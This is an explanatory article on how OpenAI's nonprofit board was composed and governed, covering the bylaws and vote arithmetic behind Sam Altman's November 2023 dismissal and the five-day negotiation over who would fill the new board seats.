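# Who chose OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis, and what the power to select directors decides

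## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a charity. By 2023 it had a large business with outside investors, but the charity, OpenAI, Inc., still controlled that business, and the charity's board of directors had final authority over both. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. Employees, managers and investors pressed for his return. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. New directors replaced them, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

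### A charity in control of a business

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners to receive it, and its directors must use its earnings for a stated purpose. OpenAI's founders wanted to advance AI for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces that phrase through the company's later history. OpenAI dropped the phrase from its mission statement in 2019, and the mission became to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people) that is safe and benefits everyone.

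The phrase was dropped because donations had fallen short of what the directors wanted to spend. In 2019 they moved the staff and the operating business into a new for-profit company under the charity. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which first-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later committed up to $13 billion. Fried and Reiter put Microsoft's share of the business at 49 per cent.

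OpenAI's investors got no say in who sat on the board, although investors on that scale normally do. Investors and employees signed agreements that the business owed its first duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI recommended in a notice that investors think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

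Not For Private Gain, a campaign that objected to later changes in this arrangement, points out that the business's duty to the mission came from a contract, the for-profit company's operating agreement. Contracts can be changed, and OpenAI had said from the start that it might revise the structure. The charity's control was more durable. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, has governed the for-profit company throughout.

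The board of OpenAI, Inc. (the "nonprofit board") was therefore a mission board, meaning it was legally required to serve a stated purpose rather than shareholders' profit.

### Boards, seats and the people who fill them

A board of directors is the group of people with final authority over an organisation. The chief executive runs the organisation from day to day and answers to the board. Take a charity that owns a hospital. Its seven directors meet every month or two, go through the accounts and decide whether to open a children's ward; its chief executive hires the nurses and keeps the ward open. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, drew the same line for a jury in 2026, in testimony that the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported. Nonprofit directors oversee and do not manage, Schizer said, and choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important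 jobs. If they conclude that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, they may properly dismiss him. (Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, at $1,500 an hour, to testify against OpenAI, but this part of the testimony is textbook material.)

Appointment means putting someone on the board, as when the hospital's directors vote to add a retired nurse. Removal means taking away a director's seat before the term ends, as the hospital's directors might do if they found that one of them secretly owned the firm that sells the hospital its bandages. A vacancy is an empty seat. If the nurse moves abroad, the hospital has six directors until someone fills hers. Removing a director and dismissing a chief executive are separate acts, but Altman held both positions and lost them on the same day.

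In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders, so when a director leaves, the remaining directors may choose the successor themselves, with no vote for anyone else. This is called a self-perpetuating board, and OpenAI, Inc. had one. People without a vote can still influence the choice. A major donor to the hospital, for example, might suggest a candidate or indicate that a donation depends on keeping someone else off the board. In OpenAI's case, the relevant selection power is the combined ability to propose, veto, appoint and remove directors, and different people may each hold part of it.

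Fried and Reiter call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can usually replace an agent who does badly, but only OpenAI's directors could replace members of the board. Most critics of such boards expect them to do too little, because the organisation needs investors' money and would struggle if it lost its founder or staff. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that directors who answer to nobody may also do too much, hurting both the investors and their own mission. They read the events of November 2023 as an example of a board doing too much. The board's defenders could reply that the directors failed because they could not withstand the pressure against them, which is closer to the usual criticism.

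### Independent of whom?

An independent director is not an employee of the organization and has no tie judged likely to bias their decisions. On a hospital's board, a retired nurse who draws no pay from the hospital would normally qualify, but a surgeon on its staff would not. The kinds of ties that count vary, and so does who judges them.

Clarke (2006), in *Setting the Record Straight*, shows that statutes, stock exchanges and scholars use "independent", "outside" and "disinterested" interchangeably, although each term describes a different director with a different job. One study of Japanese boards, for example, counted anyone with a career outside the firm as an outsider, which would include a partner at a law firm whose main client was the company. Clarke also found no solid evidence in the American research of the time that independent directors improve a company's performance. Those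 studies measured the performance of profit-seeking firms, so they offer little evidence about whether independent directors keep a charity to its purpose.

For OpenAI it helps to keep three meanings apart.

A director is *independent of management* if they do not work for the chief executive or depend on him. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were not independent because both worked under Altman while they sat on the board.

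*Independence from investors* means having no stake in the profits and no close ties to anyone who has one. A director can have this without being independent of management, or the reverse. In 2019 OpenAI listed the technology investor Reid Hoffman among its non-employee directors and, on the same page, listed his charitable foundation among its investors. Altman was the opposite case. In a footnote about who could hold a financial interest, Fried and Reiter give him as an example of an independent director at the time. Because Altman was part of management, "independent" there can only refer to money.

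*Independence in judgment* is the willingness to reach one's own conclusion and act on it when the chief executive, or everybody else, disagrees. *Director Independence Reconceived* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that the usual concern with ties to management draws attention away from "truly independent thought". This kind of independence is the hardest to check in advance, because questionnaires about salaries and shareholdings don't reveal it. Sutskever would fail most formal tests of independence, since he was an employee and held equity in the business when he left in 2024, but he wrote the case for firing his own boss.

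### The firing

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur whom Fried and Reiter list as a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

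At noon, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and they told him they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that the board had concluded, after a review, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chair but kept him on as an employee. Brockman resigned. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

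In the same announcement, the directors said that a majority of the board was independent. If independent means not employed by OpenAI, this had become true only that day, when the board went from three outsiders among six directors in the morning to three among four by the afternoon.

### The reasons the directors gave later

Most of what the public knows about the board's thinking comes from a lawsuit by Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

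Toner testified by video that the firing had no single cause. The directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" among themselves, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner tied this pattern to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A longer quotation in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* also includes complaints from two senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes". Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT. The directors learned of it from social media, the Daily Journal reported, and Toner said she was used to the board not being told things.

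McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors, but she argued that the structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Directors who meet a few times a year depend largely on what the chief executive chooses to tell them about the organisation. If they stop believing him, they lose most of their ability to oversee it, whether or not any product is unsafe.

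In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote it at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, and sent it only to the three of them, as a disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

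The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Many, perhaps all, of its screenshots came from Murati, as did some of its more serious claims. One was that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out years earlier for similar conduct. Murati had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked about it. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters", but he did not say he had been wrong about Altman. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

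The role of safety concerns in the firing remains unclear. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least in part because they feared that Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission" (summarised in Fortune, 2023). In their testimony, the directors talked mostly about honesty. The safety and honesty explanations are compatible, since a board cannot protect safety if it distrusts the information it receives, but the directors never publicly cited a specific dangerous decision as their reason for acting that Friday.

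Altman rejects the charge. On the stand, he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the board gave little justification beyond saying he had not been forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. The jury did not have to decide whether he was, because it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground (Fortune, 2026).

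### Five days

After Altman was fired, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless he came back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalls that the director was Toner and that she put it more bluntly. The answer is not absurd for a mission board, because a charity exists for its purpose, and closing an AI company could in some circumstances serve humanity better than running it. Sutskever said he could imagine such circumstances, but that his own answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

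On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They said they would go to Microsoft, which had offered Altman a new research team. Sutskever signed the letter and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

Who held the board seats had also mattered before the firing. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not proposed it because it was not feasible. He said he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened when several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, and their seats stayed empty. That autumn, Sutskever and Altman had also discussed whether Toner should leave the board after she published an article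 that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. If Toner had left and a friend of Altman's had taken one of the vacant seats, there would probably have been no majority to dismiss him.

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were giving up their seats. The power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use to a board that cannot keep control of its own seats.

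## How directors were appointed and removed before the firing

Four directors removed Altman from a board of six, and four was the minimum required under the charity's bylaws. The bylaws, or internal rules, of OpenAI, Inc. took effect on 4 January 2016. They are public because California requires charities to file them. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes them, along with the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that OpenAI had filed in Delaware.

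### Directors as their own electorate

Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, as shareholders do in a company. OpenAI's bylaws also provide for members, but the members are the directors themselves. Directors become members when they join the board and remain members until they leave.

The same people therefore have two roles, and nobody else has a vote in either. As directors, they oversee the organisation and appoint and dismiss its officers, including the chief executive. As members, they elect and remove directors, set the number of board seats and amend the bylaws.

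Electing a director took a majority of the members present at a meeting. The members were supposed to hold elections every year, but directors stayed on until they were replaced, so a board that could not agree on new directors kept its existing ones. The members could choose whether to fill a vacancy for the rest of the term. They had no deadline, and no outside body had to approve their choice. The 2016 bylaws did not require any director to be independent of management. The closest rule barred staff from the audit committee, which dealt with the outside accountants.

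Members can remove a director at any time, "with or without cause", so they need not show misconduct or give a reason. A director facing removal keeps their vote, so Altman counted as one of the six when the others worked out how many votes they needed to remove him.

### Removal by written consent

Members can remove someone without holding a meeting or telling the other members beforehand, provided enough of them sign a written consent. They need as many signatures as the votes required at a meeting where every member voted, which is four when there are six members.

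Stricter rules apply when the same people act as directors. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Each director must get 48 hours' notice of a meeting by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. A director who attends without objecting gives up the right to notice.

This difference matters because dismissing a chief executive is a job for the board, not for the members. If the four had begun with that decision, they would have had to warn Altman and Brockman two days ahead or obtain both men's signatures. They could avoid both by working in this order:

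1. Four members sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman as directors. Neither man has to know.
2. The four signatories are now the entire board. They sign a unanimous consent that dismisses Altman as chief executive and appoints Murati.

This sequence is a reconstruction from the bylaws, and the directors may have done it differently, but it fits the known facts. Brockman chaired the board, yet he wrote in a post afterwards that he had not known about the meeting to fire Altman (Fortune, 2023). Two days' warning could have changed the result if Sutskever was right that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

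### What Delaware law supplies

OpenAI's bylaws make the directors members, but its certificate of incorporation states that the corporation "shall not have any members". A certificate normally overrides a conflicting bylaw. If OpenAI had only a board and no members, four directors could not have removed Altman by written consent without his own signature, because the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter also requires every director to sign by default.

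Delaware law largely resolves the problem. OpenAI, Inc. is a nonstock corporation, one without shares. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, explain that a nonstock corporation must have members, but that a savings clause keeps it valid if it has none. Under the statute published by the Delaware General Assembly, if neither the certificate nor the bylaws set out who the members are, anyone entitled to vote for the board counts as a member. At OpenAI that again means the directors, so the result is the same whichever document one starts from, though the reasoning is rather circular. OpenAI evidently followed the bylaws in practice, because in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 it answered "yes" when asked whether it had members and whether anyone had the power to elect directors.

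The Delaware Code also sets how many votes it takes to remove a director. In an ordinary company, holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove any director, with or without cause. The same rule applies to a nonstock corporation, with members in place of shareholders and memberships in place of shares, so removal takes a majority of all members, not only of those present. Under OpenAI's bylaws, four of six members make a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), and three of those four can pass an ordinary motion, but removing a director would still take four votes.

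Delaware's defaults are looser than OpenAI's own rules on other points. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of members of nonstock corporations; quorum; proxies* (2023) sets the quorum at a third of the members unless the organisation provides otherwise, and gives a seat to whoever gets the most votes, even without a majority. Under these defaults, two people on a six-member board could have met and elected a director. OpenAI's bylaws required majorities instead. If the members failed to hold their yearly election, any one of them could still ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, to order it. A lone director could force a vote this way, though not a particular result.

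### Were the 2016 rules still in force?

At least one rule in the 2016 bylaws seems to have changed before the firing. The bylaws limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI reported eight voting directors in its tax return for 2020, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists nine. The members had probably amended the limit, which they could do by voting among themselves. They may have amended other provisions at the same time, so the 2016 text is good but not conclusive evidence of the rules in November 2023.

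Two things suggest that the majority rule survived. In its return for 2023, OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents since the previous return, so a rewrite around the time of the firing is unlikely. And *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, reports that Schizer, the expert witness for Musk, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive before October 2025. This account of his analysis is secondhand, and it concerns Altman's position as chief executive rather than his board seat. But it would be odd for the board to need only a simple majority to dismiss him as chief executive and a larger one to remove him as a director.

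### From nine directors to six

At the end of 2022 the board had nine directors: the six who were still there in November 2023, plus Shivon Zilis, a technology executive; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; and Hoffman. OpenAI counted six directors as independent in its tax return, presumably the six who were not on its staff. Related companies had paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each that year, while the other four independent directors received nothing.

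Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023. Hoffman cited a conflict of interest with his investments in other AI companies. Hurd left that summer, while running for the Republican presidential nomination. Nobody replaced them, and by November the board had six directors, which BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

The New York Times reported in November 2023, citing people familiar with the deliberations, that the remaining directors had vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, writes that the board had been considering an expert in AI safety, that Altman and Brockman stalled, and that Altman suggested his own candidates, including Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Chesky told Hagey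 that the other directors rejected Altman's suggestions because they assumed anyone he suggested must be loyal to him. Chesky was a friend of Altman's and one of the rejected candidates, so his view is hardly neutral. Sutskever's testimony gives it some support, since Sutskever was also sorting directors by how friendly they were to Altman.

Assuming Sutskever, who had not yet openly broken with Altman, would have voted with the other two executives, the board was split three against three. A seventh director would have given one side four votes, enough to remove anyone on the other side. Neither side could safely accept the other's candidate, and neither had the four votes to seat its own. The bylaws set no deadline for filling the seats, so they stayed empty.

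### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper discusses costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because someone who did not mean it would lose by taking them. One example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which gave up an early lead for the company. *Decoding Intentions* contrasts this with the release of ChatGPT, which it argues pushed competitors to cut corners.

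Altman objected to the paper. According to the New York Times, he told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman thought criticism from a director carried particular weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman had reason to complain, as most chief executives would, because a director who publicly compares the organisation unfavourably with a rival during an investigation can do it real harm. But Toner's board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, so her duty could include criticising how OpenAI had released a product.

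The more serious dispute is whether Altman then lied to other directors to push Toner off the board, as she said on a podcast in May 2024. The New York Times had reported in December 2023 that Altman called directors and told them McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley said this was false when they asked her. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection of the conversations. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told the New Yorker that Altman accepted he had been clumsy in trying to get a director removed, but denied manipulating the board. The two sides therefore agree that he wanted Toner out, but disagree about whether he misrepresented McCauley's opinion to achieve it.

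McCauley's opinion would have been valuable to Altman because removing Toner took four votes. Altman could count on his own vote and Brockman's, and Sutskever supported the removal for a time. The fourth vote had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo, unless Toner agreed to resign.

### Counting the votes

To remove a director, the members need more than half of all votes, and the total includes the vote of the person they want to remove. A board of five therefore needs three votes, a board of six or seven needs four, and a board of eight or nine needs five. The table applies this rule to the boards that existed and to some that nearly did. It assumes that D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever would have voted against Altman whenever they had a seat, except where stated, and that everyone else would have backed him.

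| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Votes against Altman | Could they remove him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 9 | 5 | 4 | No |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 17 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The same, with Sutskever backing Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Toner removed, seat left empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Toner replaced by an ally of Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |
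| One ally of Altman added | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Two allies of Altman added | 8 | 5 | 4 | No |
| One ally of the outside directors added | 7 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

Two of the three departures in 2023 were enough to make the firing possible. Once Hoffman and Zilis had left, the board had seven members, and the four who later fired Altman were already a majority. Hurd's departure left the required number of votes at four, but it did weaken Altman. With Hurd and Sutskever on his side, he would have had four of seven votes, enough to remove an outside director or seat a new one. Without Hurd, he had at most three of six, which was short of a majority.

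Hagey places the three who left in Altman's camp, but that is also open to question. Hoffman did publicly support Altman after the firing. Zilis is harder to place because she had what Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* describes as a close and complicated relationship with Musk, by then Altman's rival. On the nine-member board, the four would have needed only one of the three to join them for a majority, and nobody knows how Zilis would have voted.

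Removing Toner would not by itself have protected Altman, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have held three of the five remaining seats. But if Sutskever had stayed loyal, he, Altman and Brockman would have had the majority and the power to fill every empty seat. Replacing Toner with a friend of Altman's would have helped him even if Sutskever opposed him, because the board would have been deadlocked three to three. The outside directors needed just one more ally. If a safety expert who shared their doubts had taken the seventh seat, they could have removed Altman without Sutskever.

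The majority rule is the same in every row of the table, but the result depends on when directors resigned and whether anyone filled their seats. The directors who resigned in 2023 were not trying to decide whether Altman kept his job. Under these bylaws, a chief executive who wanted to be safe from removal had to pay as much attention to vacancies as to the sitting directors.

After the removals, four directors remained, and any three of them could elect new ones. Sutskever changed sides on 20 November, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still elect directors without him. Nobody could lawfully join the board unless at least two of those three agreed.

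## How the replacement directors were chosen in November 2023

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo therefore had a veto over every new director throughout the bargaining. Altman, Brockman, the employees, the investors and Microsoft had no vote, but they could make it very hard for the directors to refuse them. This pressure began on the day of the firing, when OpenAI's executives told the board that they would all quit unless it resigned that night.

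If all four directors had resigned on Friday night, nobody would have had a vote on their successors, and someone would probably have had to ask a Delaware court to intervene. Altman's supporters therefore needed the directors to choose a new board before they left, which gave the directors most of their bargaining power.

### Saturday 18 November: Taylor and the first threats

The fullest account of the negotiations is *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article from December 2023 that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. The reporters interviewed more than 25 people, mostly unnamed. Many of these sources presumably took sides, so their claims about who wanted what warrant some caution.

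Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help steady the company. Customers were thinking of moving to rivals, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's best people. More than two dozen supporters came to Altman's house in San Francisco that day to lobby for his return. Murati, whom the directors had named interim chief executive the day before, joined them and told the board that she could not stay in the job. Fortune (2026) describes texts from the days of the ouster in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

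The directors were considering taking Sam Altman back, but they wanted new colleagues on the board who could control him. They favoured Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce who had also chaired Twitter's board. Everyone soon accepted Taylor, and he agreed to help the two sides negotiate.

It is less clear who first suggested Taylor. Bloomberg reported that weekend that he was on a list of possible directors that investors had drawn up in case the board stepped down. The New York Times reported that the board had "encouraged" his addition. The directors may have backed a name that investors had already raised. Taylor was the only newcomer nobody is known to have objected to.

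Fortune (2023) summarised a Forbes report that investors also planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing resources. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's supercomputers, so losing them could have stopped its work within days. The report relied on anonymous sources, and there is no sign that anyone carried out the threat. The same Fortune page relays a report in The Verge that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate Altman, then hesitated. It missed a 5 p.m. deadline that employees had set for a mass resignation.

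Microsoft was working on a different plan. That evening its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, the company's president and top lawyer. Smith's staff had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Altman replied only "kk". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the message among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

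Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion. That would have matched the employees' pay and their unvested equity (shares OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own). It was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

### Sunday 19 November: no agreement on names

Altman and his allies set another deadline, saying everyone would leave unless the directors resigned by 10 a.m. on Sunday. Altman went to OpenAI's office to be there when the company announced his return. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent the day in video meetings from their homes.

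Fortune (2023) reported that day that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but would not do so officially, and that they were vetting candidates to succeed them. Nadella was leading the talks between the factions. The directors' position makes sense for people who had accepted losing their seats but still cared who got them, though it also looks like indecision, and their critics took it that way.

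By Sunday the two sides were arguing mainly about who would join the board. The directors said they were open to Altman's return if they could agree with him on new members. Altman's side suggested Penny Pritzker, commerce secretary under President Obama, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware and later ran Google's cloud business. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brian Chesky, the Airbnb chief executive whom the old board had rejected, was being considered again, along with the businesswoman Laurene Powell Jobs.

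They also disagreed about Altman. He wanted to rejoin the board and, according to press reports, wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing. The directors wanted to keep him off the board and have a law firm review his leadership. A statement clearing him would have undermined that review.

With no deal by evening, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. They had been looking for someone since Saturday in case the talks failed. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, had reportedly turned down executive posts. Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies.

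Shear was known for wanting to develop AI slowly, but he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that he was not "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He added that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear could not make the staff stay. Altman left the building and told Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft.

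### Monday 20 November: the staff letter

Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and invited their colleagues to join them. At 4:30 a.m. a frightened OpenAI employee phoned D'Angelo and said the company would collapse unless he resigned within half an hour, but D'Angelo hung up and stayed on the board.

The staff letter came out that morning with about 500 signatures and eventually had 745, nearly the whole staff. It demanded that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, then reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign. The signatories suggested directors such as Taylor and Will Hurd, the former congressman who had left the board that summer. By Monday, the directors, the investors and the staff had all put forward or backed Taylor.

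Microsoft's offer gave the letter much of its force. An employee who resigns usually loses a salary and any unvested equity, and OpenAI equity could be worth a great deal because investors were arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. If Microsoft matched both, leaving would cost the employee little. The planned share sale also gave many employees a financial reason to want Altman back, since his removal had put the sale at risk. Their loyalty to him may still have been sincere, but the number of signatures is poor evidence of what the staff thought about the charity's mission or whether Altman had misled the board.

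Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so nobody can know how many of the 745 signers would have left. But if even a few dozen leading researchers had meant it, that would have been enough to put pressure on the directors.

Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff was believable because, if OpenAI was going to fall apart, Microsoft was better off hiring them itself than letting Google do it. Nadella would have preferred OpenAI to survive with Altman in charge. He said in his deposition that the plan "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. At the trial he told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

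Sutskever's signature on the letter divided the directors but did not end their legal majority. He later voted with the rest of the board to reinstate Altman. At the trial, he called this reversal "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

### Tuesday 21 November: the text thread

On Tuesday morning Altman texted Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that he had "a positive update, ish". Nadella later added Smith to the thread, which Musk's lawyers used as an exhibit. The first public version had the names of the unsuccessful candidates blacked out, and many of those names came out only when Nadella testified in May 2026.

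The initial plan was for a board of five. Nadella asked Altman whether it would still be Summers, another person and "you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and that the other seats were "still up in air". Meanwhile, Shear was talking to the remaining directors.

Larry Summers, an economist, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* (2023) describes his lucrative second career advising companies on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley. He had also taken an interest in AI, predicting that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class", meaning that it would take over highly skilled work before other jobs (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

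Altman then asked Nadella whether one candidate would be acceptable. Nadella answered no, and Scott followed with "strong strong no". GeekWire's report on the unredacted thread identifies the person Scott rejected as Greene. Scott later suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

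| Candidate | Background | Who raised the name | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Founder of VMware, former head of Google Cloud | Altman's side, by 19 November | Nadella and Scott refused |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive, former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella objected |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Joined the board in March 2024 |
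| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Not reported | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive, Netflix director | Smith | None reported |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith | Scott agreed |
| Amy Rao, Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb, Jeff Weiner | Mostly technology and finance executives; Rao co-chaired Human Rights Watch | Scott | None reported |
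| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | Himself, as a joke | Nadella gave a thumbs-down |
| Larry Summers | Former Treasury secretary | Already in the plan | Smith objected; Altman accepted |

Nadella described the concern that ruled out Greene and Gordon as competition with Microsoft, which is a separate organization from the charity. The charity might reasonably have had its own worry about a director with ties to Google or Amazon, because OpenAI competed with them too. But a director who knew those companies could also have helped if OpenAI one day wanted to buy computing from them.

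Nobody on the list had made a career in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". That was sensible for an investor to want after that week's crisis. But a board responsible for a mission also has to consider whether the company is doing something it shouldn't, and experience of running Netflix or Xerox is less obviously useful for that.

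### From five seats to three

Later that Tuesday, Altman proposed a smaller board to the Microsoft executives: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Under this plan, Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

No published message explains why the planned board shrank from five directors to three. One possible explanation depends on whom Nadella meant by "you three". If he meant Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, which would fit what came next, the original five were those three, Summers and a fifth person on whom nobody had yet agreed. The old directors did not want Altman on the board. Without him and the undecided fifth member, the board would be Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, as it was in the end. This is a guess, but it would mean that the negotiators settled on the people to whom no side objected strongly enough to walk away.

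Smith objected to Summers, writing that he was smart but "so mercurial", and too risky. He also warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". With three directors, two votes would be enough to dismiss a chief executive. D'Angelo had already voted to fire Altman once. If he did so again and Taylor disagreed, Summers would have the deciding vote.

Altman did not argue with Smith. He wrote that he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers and the state of the talks, then added: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella didn't say no. He asked for Summers's phone number so that he could call him that night. (GeekWire places this exchange in the evening, but its earlier report gives 2:38 p.m. as the time of Altman's closing message of thanks. The order of the messages is clear even if the clock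 times are not.)

Altman may have been referring to Summers, the loss of his own board seat, or the whole bargain as "bullshit". In each case, he was accepting terms he disliked.

### Who first named Summers?

The best evidence, a Honolulu Star-Advertiser report, indicates that D'Angelo suggested Summers when he and Altman talked on Tuesday to break the deadlock, and that Altman liked the idea. Summers then spoke with D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others, who asked for his views on AI and management. He wanted to be sure he could act as a broker between the sides.

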